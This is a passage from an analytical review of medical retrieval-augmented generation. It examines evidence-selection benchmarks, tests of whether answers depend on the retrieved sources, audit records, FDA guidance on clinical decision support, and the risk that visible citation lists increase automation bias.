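Answers from memory are probably less of a problem here than for the metformin question, because a model is unlikely to have learned during training details such as the size of this patient's graft. The reasons for an operation are easier to guess. In the aneurysm case, the patient's relative mentioned the aneurysm and the repair in the question, and a model with ordinary medical knowledge could explain much of the rest.

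### Where doctors and models disagree

*MedPAIR* (Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues, 2025) compared human relevance labels with estimates of what matters to a model. Thirty-six physician trainees, mostly at an advanced stage, answered multiple-choice questions about patients and labeled each sentence of the patient's description as highly relevant, of low relevance or irrelevant. The study kept labels only when the trainee had answered the question correctly, which left fewer than half of the 6,224 responses. The final dataset has 1,300 questions.

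ContextCite, the deletion-based method, estimated each sentence's influence for three open models. GPT-4o labelled the sentences itself, following the same instructions as the trainees.

| Model | Source of its labels | Agreement with the trainees |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | ContextCite | 65.9% |
| Qwen-14B | ContextCite | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o | Its own judgement | 47.7% |
| Qwen-72B | ContextCite | 44.9% |

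Hao and colleagues interpret this as a mismatch between model and expert judgements. But for the three open models, the comparison is between the sentences trainees consider relevant and those that seem to influence the model's answer. These differ a lot even for Llama-70B, the closest match, so a filter that agreed perfectly with the trainees would be a poor guide to which sentences had influenced these models.

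Hao and colleagues acknowledge that ContextCite itself makes errors. The sentences were also part of the question, so the study is about choosing clues from a case description. Results may differ for retrieved passages.

They then removed every sentence that wasn't highly relevant and asked GPT-4o again. They did this separately with the trainees' labels and with the labels from two of the open models, which kept as many sentences as the trainees had. The questions came from four existing collections:

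| Labels used to choose the sentences | MMLU | JAMA | MedBullets | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with all sentences | 95.6% | 68.5% | 74.5% | 16.4% |
| Trainees | +0.8 | +10.2 | +9.6 | +24.8 |
| Qwen-72B | −1.8 | +4.0 | +2.3 | +24.6 |
| Llama-70B | −2.4 | +0.7 | +0.1 | +22.4 |

The trainees' labels worked best, which is a good reason to use experts to train a filter. But labels from Qwen-72B, which agreed least with the trainees, helped more on every collection than labels from Llama-70B, which agreed most. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, but agreement with the trainees was clearly not the only thing that made a selection useful to GPT-4o.

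Removing sentences also made some correct answers wrong. Hao and colleagues call the share of lost answers the "spurious rate". If *f(S)* is the model's answer with all sentences, *f(S⁺)* its answer with only the highly relevant ones and *Y* the correct answer, then:

$$\text{spurious rate} = \frac{\text{number of questions with } f(S) = Y \text{ and } f(S^+) \ne Y}{\text{number of questions with } f(S) = Y}$$

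The rate ranged from 2.1% to 6.5% for GPT-4o across the four collections, and from 8.8% to 18.5% for Qwen-14B. It comes closer to testing faithfulness than an agreement score, because it measures a change in the answer. But "spurious" is too strong a word for it. The trainees' instructions defined low-relevance sentences as ones that might help rule out alternatives, so some of the lost answers may have depended on legitimate clues. A low rate also doesn't show that the model used the remaining sentences, since a model that answered from memory would lose no answers.

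### What selection scores are good for

Selection benchmarks are a good measure of something narrower, a filter's ability to find the evidence that experts want. In the 2026 results, even the best system missed about a third of the essential sentences. If a hospital used such a filter to decide what the generator receives, the generator could not recover those sentences. Kim and colleagues similarly used expert labels to find where medical RAG loses evidence, which final accuracy alone could not have shown.

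The scores also help with choosing settings. Irankhah and Fodeh had several models select sentences for the development cases. Keeping only the sentences chosen by a majority gave a precision of 72.9%, a recall of 42.2% and an F1 of 53.4%. Requiring only one vote lowered precision to 64.7% but raised recall to 63.6% and F1 to 64.2%. Irankhah and Fodeh suggest that missing evidence does more harm than extra sentences. This can't be established from F1, and they didn't measure the effect on the answers, but a hospital that considers omissions more dangerous could use the same figures to choose the one-vote rule.

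Labels also let developers see what kinds of mistakes a filter makes. One question in Shields-Menard and colleagues' error analysis asked why doctors had used a procedure instead of a medication. Their model marked as essential two sentences that contained the procedure's abbreviation but no reason for choosing it. For a question about a patient's oxygen flow, it rejected a sentence that mentioned hypoxia and respiratory failure. In both cases, the model seems to have matched words and missed the medical connection. A developer can look for more such cases and correct them without knowing anything about the generator.

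Because the score doesn't depend on the answer, a hospital can compare filters before it chooses a generator, and the comparison still holds if the generator changes.

### What a benchmark of faithfulness would need

End-to-end medical benchmarks score the answers as well. MRAG covers tasks in English and Chinese and compares how retrieval methods, models and prompts affect the answers. MedRGB, which Ngo and colleagues introduced in 2024, also tests whether models can recognise insufficient evidence, combine information from several documents and handle documents that contain errors. Such tests can reveal when a system selects good evidence but still gives bad answers.

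Benchmarks of evidence selection don't necessarily reward answers that depend on the evidence. If a document contains a planted error and the benchmark gives credit for the correct answer, a model can score very well by ignoring the document and answering from memory. That is desirable when the document is wrong, but the same model might also ignore a new guideline, and no one could tell this from its score.

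To bear on faithfulness, a benchmark would have to change the evidence and check what happens to the answer. It would need at least the following:

- **Answers from the scored selection.** The generator should receive the selected passages and nothing else from the candidate set.
- **Runs without passages.** These show which questions the generator can answer from memory, and for which questions a correct answer is weak evidence of reading.
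- **Paired passages.** The two versions should differ in one plausible fact, and each should have its own correct answer.
- **Sets with no valid evidence.** The system should get credit for saying that it found none, even if it could have produced the right answer from memory.

For the paired passages, a simple score would count a question only when the answer is right for both versions. If *S* leads to the answer *a* and the edited set *S′* leads to *a′*, the score over *N* questions is:

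$$\text{paired score} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\, g(q_i, S_i) = a_i \ \text{and}\ g(q_i, S'_i) = a'_i \,\big]$$

The two generators that shared a selection F1 of 0.67 would get different scores on the metformin question. The one that uses the passages would get 1 because its answer changes from 30 to 25, while the one that answers from memory would get 0.

A model that refuses to repeat a false dose limit may be behaving safely, and a benchmark shouldn't penalise it for that. Details of a patient's history or a fictional hospital's protocol are better facts to alter, because either version could be true. In the aneurysm case, the benchmark's builders could rewrite the note so that the aneurysm was intact but growing fast. An answer that still blamed a rupture would not have come from the note. The builders would have to change every mention of the rupture to avoid the problem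 that Abbas and colleagues had with unedited titles.

Soni and colleagues, who organised ArchEHR-QA, planned a manual review of the best 2025 entries that would check, among other things, whether the answers used general knowledge. Reviewers can spot a statement that isn't in the note, but if it is in the note, they can't tell whether the model took it from there or from general knowledge. Pairing each note with an edited version could help distinguish the two, and the existing labels show which sentences to edit. The main extra work would be for clinicians to write the second version of each note and a second reference answer.

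## What a clinician or auditor can check in the record

Benchmarks test a system before a hospital relies on it, but a doctor who doubts an answer from a system already in use has only its record to go on. The last premise in the case for a filter is that people can find errors by reading that record. A good record makes some errors easy to see, but others don't appear in any record.

### What the record should hold

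The filter's log covers only one step. For the metformin question, a record of the whole process might contain the following:

| Entry | Metformin example | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The doctor's question and any rewritten version sent to the retriever | Whether the system searched for the right thing |
| Candidates | All five passages, with sources and dates | Whether a source is out of date |
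| Decisions | Two kept and three discarded, with scores and threshold | Whether the filter dropped a rule the patient needs |
| Reasons | "Patient already takes metformin", next to the rule on starting | Whether the reason makes medical sense |
| Filter | Its version and what it was trained to predict | What "keep" means, and whether an update changed it |
| Prompt | The exact text the generator received | Whether the kept passages arrived |
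| Answer | The text, its citations and the generator's version | Whether each citation supports its statement |

In Kim and colleagues' case of the child with ehrlichiosis, the rewritten query would have shown that the system was searching for evidence on parvovirus.

The exact prompt matters because a passage that the filter kept can still be lost before it reaches the model. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) proposes a general standard for records of AI answers and reports tests of a system that the authors' own organisation develops. In 118 of 221 selected cases, the software that assembled the prompt had cut out the text containing the answer. After they repaired the software, the text reached the model in all 221. A log that ended with the filter's decisions would have listed such passages as kept.

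Their standard also covers source versions and content hashes, which are short codes computed from a document's contents that change if anyone alters the document. The record must mark any missing value as missing and include the reason. If a filter crashes on a passage, for example, a recorded score of 0 would look like a judgement that the passage was irrelevant.

Ozturk and Aydiner point out that a record can be complete and unaltered and still describe a wrong answer.

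### At the bedside and in an audit

According to Ozturk and Aydiner, a front-line user, such as a doctor, uses the record to decide whether to rely on a claim, challenge it or escalate it. An auditor wants to use the same record to reconstruct what the system did without special access from the vendor.

The doctor with the metformin patient has a few minutes. She needs to see the sentence on reassessing treatment next to the label text it is based on, with the label's date, and perhaps a warning that the filter discarded a passage containing a safety limit. A full record is far too long to read between patients. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026) describes HEG-TKG, a system for rare diseases that stores well over 100 linked facts for each question.

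An auditor can use the full record and compare thousands of records. If the hospital discovers that the old creatinine limit is still in its collection, the auditor can find every answer for which the filter kept that passage and identify the patients concerned, which no doctor looking at one answer could do. The auditor can also have experts read a sample of discarded passages to estimate how often the filter removes something relevant.

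An audit may find an error only after a doctor has acted on it, and the auditor needs the old documents and software as well as the log. If the hospital has since overwritten the label or replaced the filter, the auditor may be unable to repeat the decision. Ozturk and Aydiner have proposed tests of whether such evidence can be restored after an update, but have not yet run them.

### Which errors leave a trace

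A complete record exposes some errors to anyone who reads it carefully, and others only to a reader who brings outside knowledge or runs a further test:

| Error | Visible in the record? | What it takes to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about another drug or disease | Yes | Comparing the names in the passage and the question |
| Right passage, misread by the generator | Yes | Comparing the answer with the passage |
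| Contradictory passages | Yes, if the retriever found both | Reading both |
| Needed passage discarded | Yes, if the log includes discarded text | Reading the discarded passages |
| Outdated guidance | Partly | A date, and knowing that the guidance has changed |
| False statement in a source | Partly | Medical knowledge or a second source |
| Needed evidence never retrieved | No | A separate search |
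| Answer from memory | No | Changing the evidence and asking again |

A reader could catch some errors that automatic checks miss, such as evidence about the wrong drug. *Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) describes answers that present one drug's clinical evidence as if it were about another. A doctor might ask about a newly approved drug and get an older drug's trial results. Every statement comes from a real document, so the answer passes the usual checks for support, invented content and genuine citations.

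Caruzzo and colleagues tested 13 models on a benchmark that systematically varied the conditions. Under the hardest conditions, between 8% and 87% of answers had this fault, depending on the model. The rate reached 86.7% among models fine-tuned on medical or biomedical text, and they conclude that specialisation makes the problem worse.

The fault also occurred in a deployed system, which reflects daily use better than the hardest conditions do. The rate was 7.8% across 740 drug-disease pairs (about 58 pairs) and 13.6% for recently approved drugs. The higher rate is worrying because new drugs are among the main reasons to use retrieval.

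To find the cause, Caruzzo and colleagues removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents. The models then stopped attributing evidence to the wrong drug, but all the remaining failures were made-up content. A filter that correctly discards passages about the wrong drug could therefore replace errors a reader can trace to a passage with errors that have no source. The system would also need to indicate when no evidence is left after filtering.

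Caruzzo and colleagues propose a check that the cited evidence applies to the drug in the question. Compared with human judgements, the check had a precision of 97.0% and a recall of 98.7%. If those rates held for the 740 pairs, it would flag about 59, including two false alarms, and miss about one that it should have flagged. They say no existing evaluation framework includes such a check.

A name check would not catch the metformin passage on starting treatment, because the passage concerns the right drug but the wrong situation. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) describes a similar error in search agents, which find true evidence for a similar question and give that question's answer instead of answering the one they were asked. Prompting the agents to check the question's exact conditions made this error less common but did not eliminate it. A doctor could spot the problem with the metformin passage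 from the word "start", if the display includes the passage's text and not only its title.

*Position: CARE-RAG* tested models on guidelines for written exposure therapy, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, and found that they made errors even when they had the authoritative passages. Such errors can occur even when the filter works well, but a reader can find them by comparing the answer with the passage.

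### Old, contradictory and false sources

Dates help a doctor notice outdated guidance, but the doctor must also know that something newer exists. If the retriever finds only the old metformin label, its date doesn't show that the FDA changed the rule in 2016. If the retriever finds both labels, the doctor can see that they disagree, and the dates suggest which one to follow.

It is less clear how much contradictory sources harm the answers themselves. In *When Evidence Contradicts*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) wrote six standard questions about each of 1,476 medicines, such as how to use it and what its side effects are. They found PubMed abstracts published between 1975 and 2025 for 1,074 of the medicines. They gave five open models up to five abstracts per question, and a program measured how many words each answer shared with the official Australian leaflet for patients.

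Javadi and colleagues chose the abstracts in three ways. The average overlap across the models was 0.131 with the highest-ranked abstracts, 0.118 with those that contradicted the others least, and 0.114 with those that contradicted the others most. The researchers report that contradictory abstracts lowered overlap by 18.2%, but these averages give a drop of about 13%. Most of that drop also occurred with the least contradictory abstracts, so it probably came from leaving out the highest-ranked ones. Overlap was only about 3.5% lower with the most contradictory abstracts than with the least contradictory.

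The study is therefore weak evidence that contradictions themselves make answers much worse. It also can't isolate the effect of outdated sources, because the ranking favoured newer abstracts as well as similar ones. Word overlap is a crude measure in medicine, since an answer with the wrong dose can share nearly all its words with the correct answer.

The study is more useful for showing that a recent source may still disagree with the rest of the literature. Abstracts with high contradiction scores became more common over time and made up around half or more of those published from 2010 onwards, so a filter that kept only the newest passages would not remove the conflict.

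A source can also be wrong. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) gives the example of a passage that supports the false claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. Aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness, in these children. A reader who checks the claim only against the passage would find that they match. *MedRAGChecker* therefore also compares claims with a medical knowledge graph, which gives the reader a second source. This helps only if the graph contains the relevant fact and is up to date.

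### What no log can show

When the retriever misses a needed passage, the log has no entry for it. The list of candidates may look complete, especially to a doctor who doesn't know the missing guideline. An auditor with the query and a copy of the collection can run a different search, but it will find only passages in the collection.

Post-rationalised citations aren't obvious from the record either, but the record makes them easier to investigate. If it includes the full prompt and the model's version, the auditor can test the answer with a counterfactual edit, which means changing a source and checking whether the answer changes with it. Ozturk and Aydiner tried this on five cases in their own system, and all five answers followed the changed source. They treat the result as a partial observation because they did not complete the planned test.

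### Fifteen planted errors

Ahmed and colleagues come closer to testing whether a record exposes bad evidence. HEG-TKG answers questions about three pairs of easily confused neuromuscular diseases, using a knowledge graph that links each fact to a PubMed number. The researchers planted 15 false statements in its evidence, five for each pair:

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| The answer stayed correct | 12 |
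| The answer mixed the false statement with correct knowledge | 1 |
| The answer followed the false statement | 2 |

Both answers that followed the false evidence gave dangerous treatment advice. One said corticosteroids are harmful in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, for which they are standard treatment. The other recommended corticosteroids as the first treatment for Guillain-Barré syndrome and dismissed intravenous immunoglobulin, which does work. With only 15 cases, the 95% interval for the rate of such failures runs from 4% to 38%.

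Ahmed and colleagues describe all 15 errors as detectable, because a clinician can trace each claim to its source. This describes what the system's design allows, not how many errors clinicians found. In 12 of the 15 cases, the answer contained no false claim to find. A neurologist would probably reject the advice on Duchenne without looking at any source, but a general practitioner who had never treated the disease would have to open the source and read it critically.

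Ahmed and colleagues attribute the 12 correct answers to what the model learned in training, which overrode the planted evidence. If that is right, the stored evidence didn't determine the answers on those points, and a clinician who took the record as an explanation would be mistaken. This would contradict their statement that a clinician can trace any claim, with or without a citation, to the evidence that informed it.

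The citations were good, but the 99% agreement that Ahmed and colleagues report overstates their quality. GPT-4.1 compared 200 claims with the abstracts they cited, and the 99% includes every claim that the abstract didn't contradict. The abstract directly supported only 53% of the claims, and most of the other abstracts were on topic but didn't state the claim. One of the two contradicted claims cited a review of a different nerve disease, and the other gave a figure of 6% where the paper gave 4.2%. A careful reader could find both errors. An expert on the study's clinician panel flagged two sources as off-topic, so specialists who examine the citations can find bad ones.

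Ahmed and colleagues found that an ordinary RAG system with overlapping sources produced no verifiable citations, but they had given it passages without PubMed numbers. They conclude that traceability requires a graph. However, a filter could pass on an identifier with each passage, so the result isn't evidence against text-based records.

### What the FDA expects a clinician to review

US law gives developers a reason to keep such records. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that it must be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when making decisions about a patient.

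The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets this. The guidance is not binding, and developers can meet the criterion in other ways. It recommends that they do the following:

- describe in plain language how the software produces its recommendations, what data it relies on and how it performed in validation
- identify the sources, such as a practice guideline with its date or version
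- point out missing or unexpected patient data
- put the information that matters most for the decision first, and make further detail available without overloading the reader

One example in the guidance is a tool that ranks chemotherapy drugs using published studies. Under the guidance, the tool should explain how the studies were selected and summarise the strength of each, including the number of patients and whether the trial was randomised. A selection log could supply the source versions and part of the explanation, but it would not supply the validation results or show how a guideline's criteria apply to the patient.

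In the FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet the criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. Attaching a log to a sepsis alarm therefore wouldn't satisfy it.

The criterion concerns what the software is intended to enable. Under the guidance, developers may need usability testing in some cases, but a product could in principle qualify without anyone measuring how many errors doctors catch. Meeting the criterion is therefore weak evidence that people find errors by reading the record.

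### Whether a visible list of evidence helps

The FDA also warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. It can lead people to follow wrong advice or overlook something the system didn't mention. In the metformin case, a doctor might stop the drug because the answer recommended stopping it, or forget to recheck kidney function because the answer left it out. According to the guidance, the bias grows when a decision is urgent. Ozturk and Aydiner cite human-factors research from 1997 that describes both this problem and the opposite one, in which people reject sound help from a machine.

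A record meant to counter automation bias could worsen it, because a doctor may take a tidy list of sources as a sign that someone has already checked the answer. Van Dort and Heuss cite earlier work in which explanations raised users' trust even when they were misleading, and warn that shallow citing may give RAG only an illusion of verifiability. *Position: Retrieval-Augmented Systems Can Be Dangerous Medical Communicators* (2025) argues that a medical answer can mislead even if each sentence is accurate and comes from a trusted site, because the system takes facts out of context or omits relevant ones. Citations could make such a misleading answer more convincing.

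When Ahmed and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to cite PubMed without giving it any documents, it produced 577 different PubMed IDs. Only 15.3% led to relevant papers, while 78.9% led to real papers in unrelated fields. A doctor who checked only that a paper existed would usually be wrongly reassured.

Three language models acting as judges also couldn't tell good references from bad ones by appearance. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the verifiability of HEG-TKG's answers at 4.59 and that of answers written without documents at 4.34. After they received a report on which citations were real and relevant, the scores were 4.65 and 1.38. Doctors may be better than these models at telling good references from bad. Three neurologists, who didn't know which system had written each answer, rated HEG-TKG 0.67 to 1.65 points higher for verifiability.

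The visible evidence made the answers seem easier to check, but it did not clearly make them safer or more complete. The neurologists' ratings of how safe the answers were for non-experts did not differ significantly between the two systems, and both systems covered about the same share of the expected clinical content. This is not a problem if doctors check the answers, but a rating of verifiability doesn't measure whether they do.

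More trust in the system is harmful when it extends to wrong answers. Suppose that doctors accept 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones without a record, and 95% and 60% with one. The gap between the two rates shrinks from 40 points to 35, so by this measure the record makes them worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. A useful record would instead lower their acceptance of wrong answers, for example to 20%.

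A list of sources can mislead partly because the interface presents it as a neat set of references. The interface could instead highlight discarded safety limits, conflicting passages and old dates. Software can also do the most tedious checks, as Caruzzo and colleagues' check for the wrong drug does. Audits can still be useful even if most doctors never open the log, because a single auditor can find an error that affects many patients. If the evidence were hidden, doctors could still trust a fluent answer and would have less chance of finding out that it was wrong.

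These replies are convincing reasons to keep a record, but they don't show that doctors will use it well at the bedside. To find out, researchers would have to give doctors both correct and wrong answers, with and without the record, and measure which answers they accept, which sources they open and how long they take.

Of the 157 medical RAG studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, most did not check whether sources supported the system's answers. Only 12 evaluated whether citations were correct, and only 9 evaluated how the system handled contradictions. Among the 17 studies that went beyond offline tests, one evaluated citations and one evaluated how contradictions were handled.
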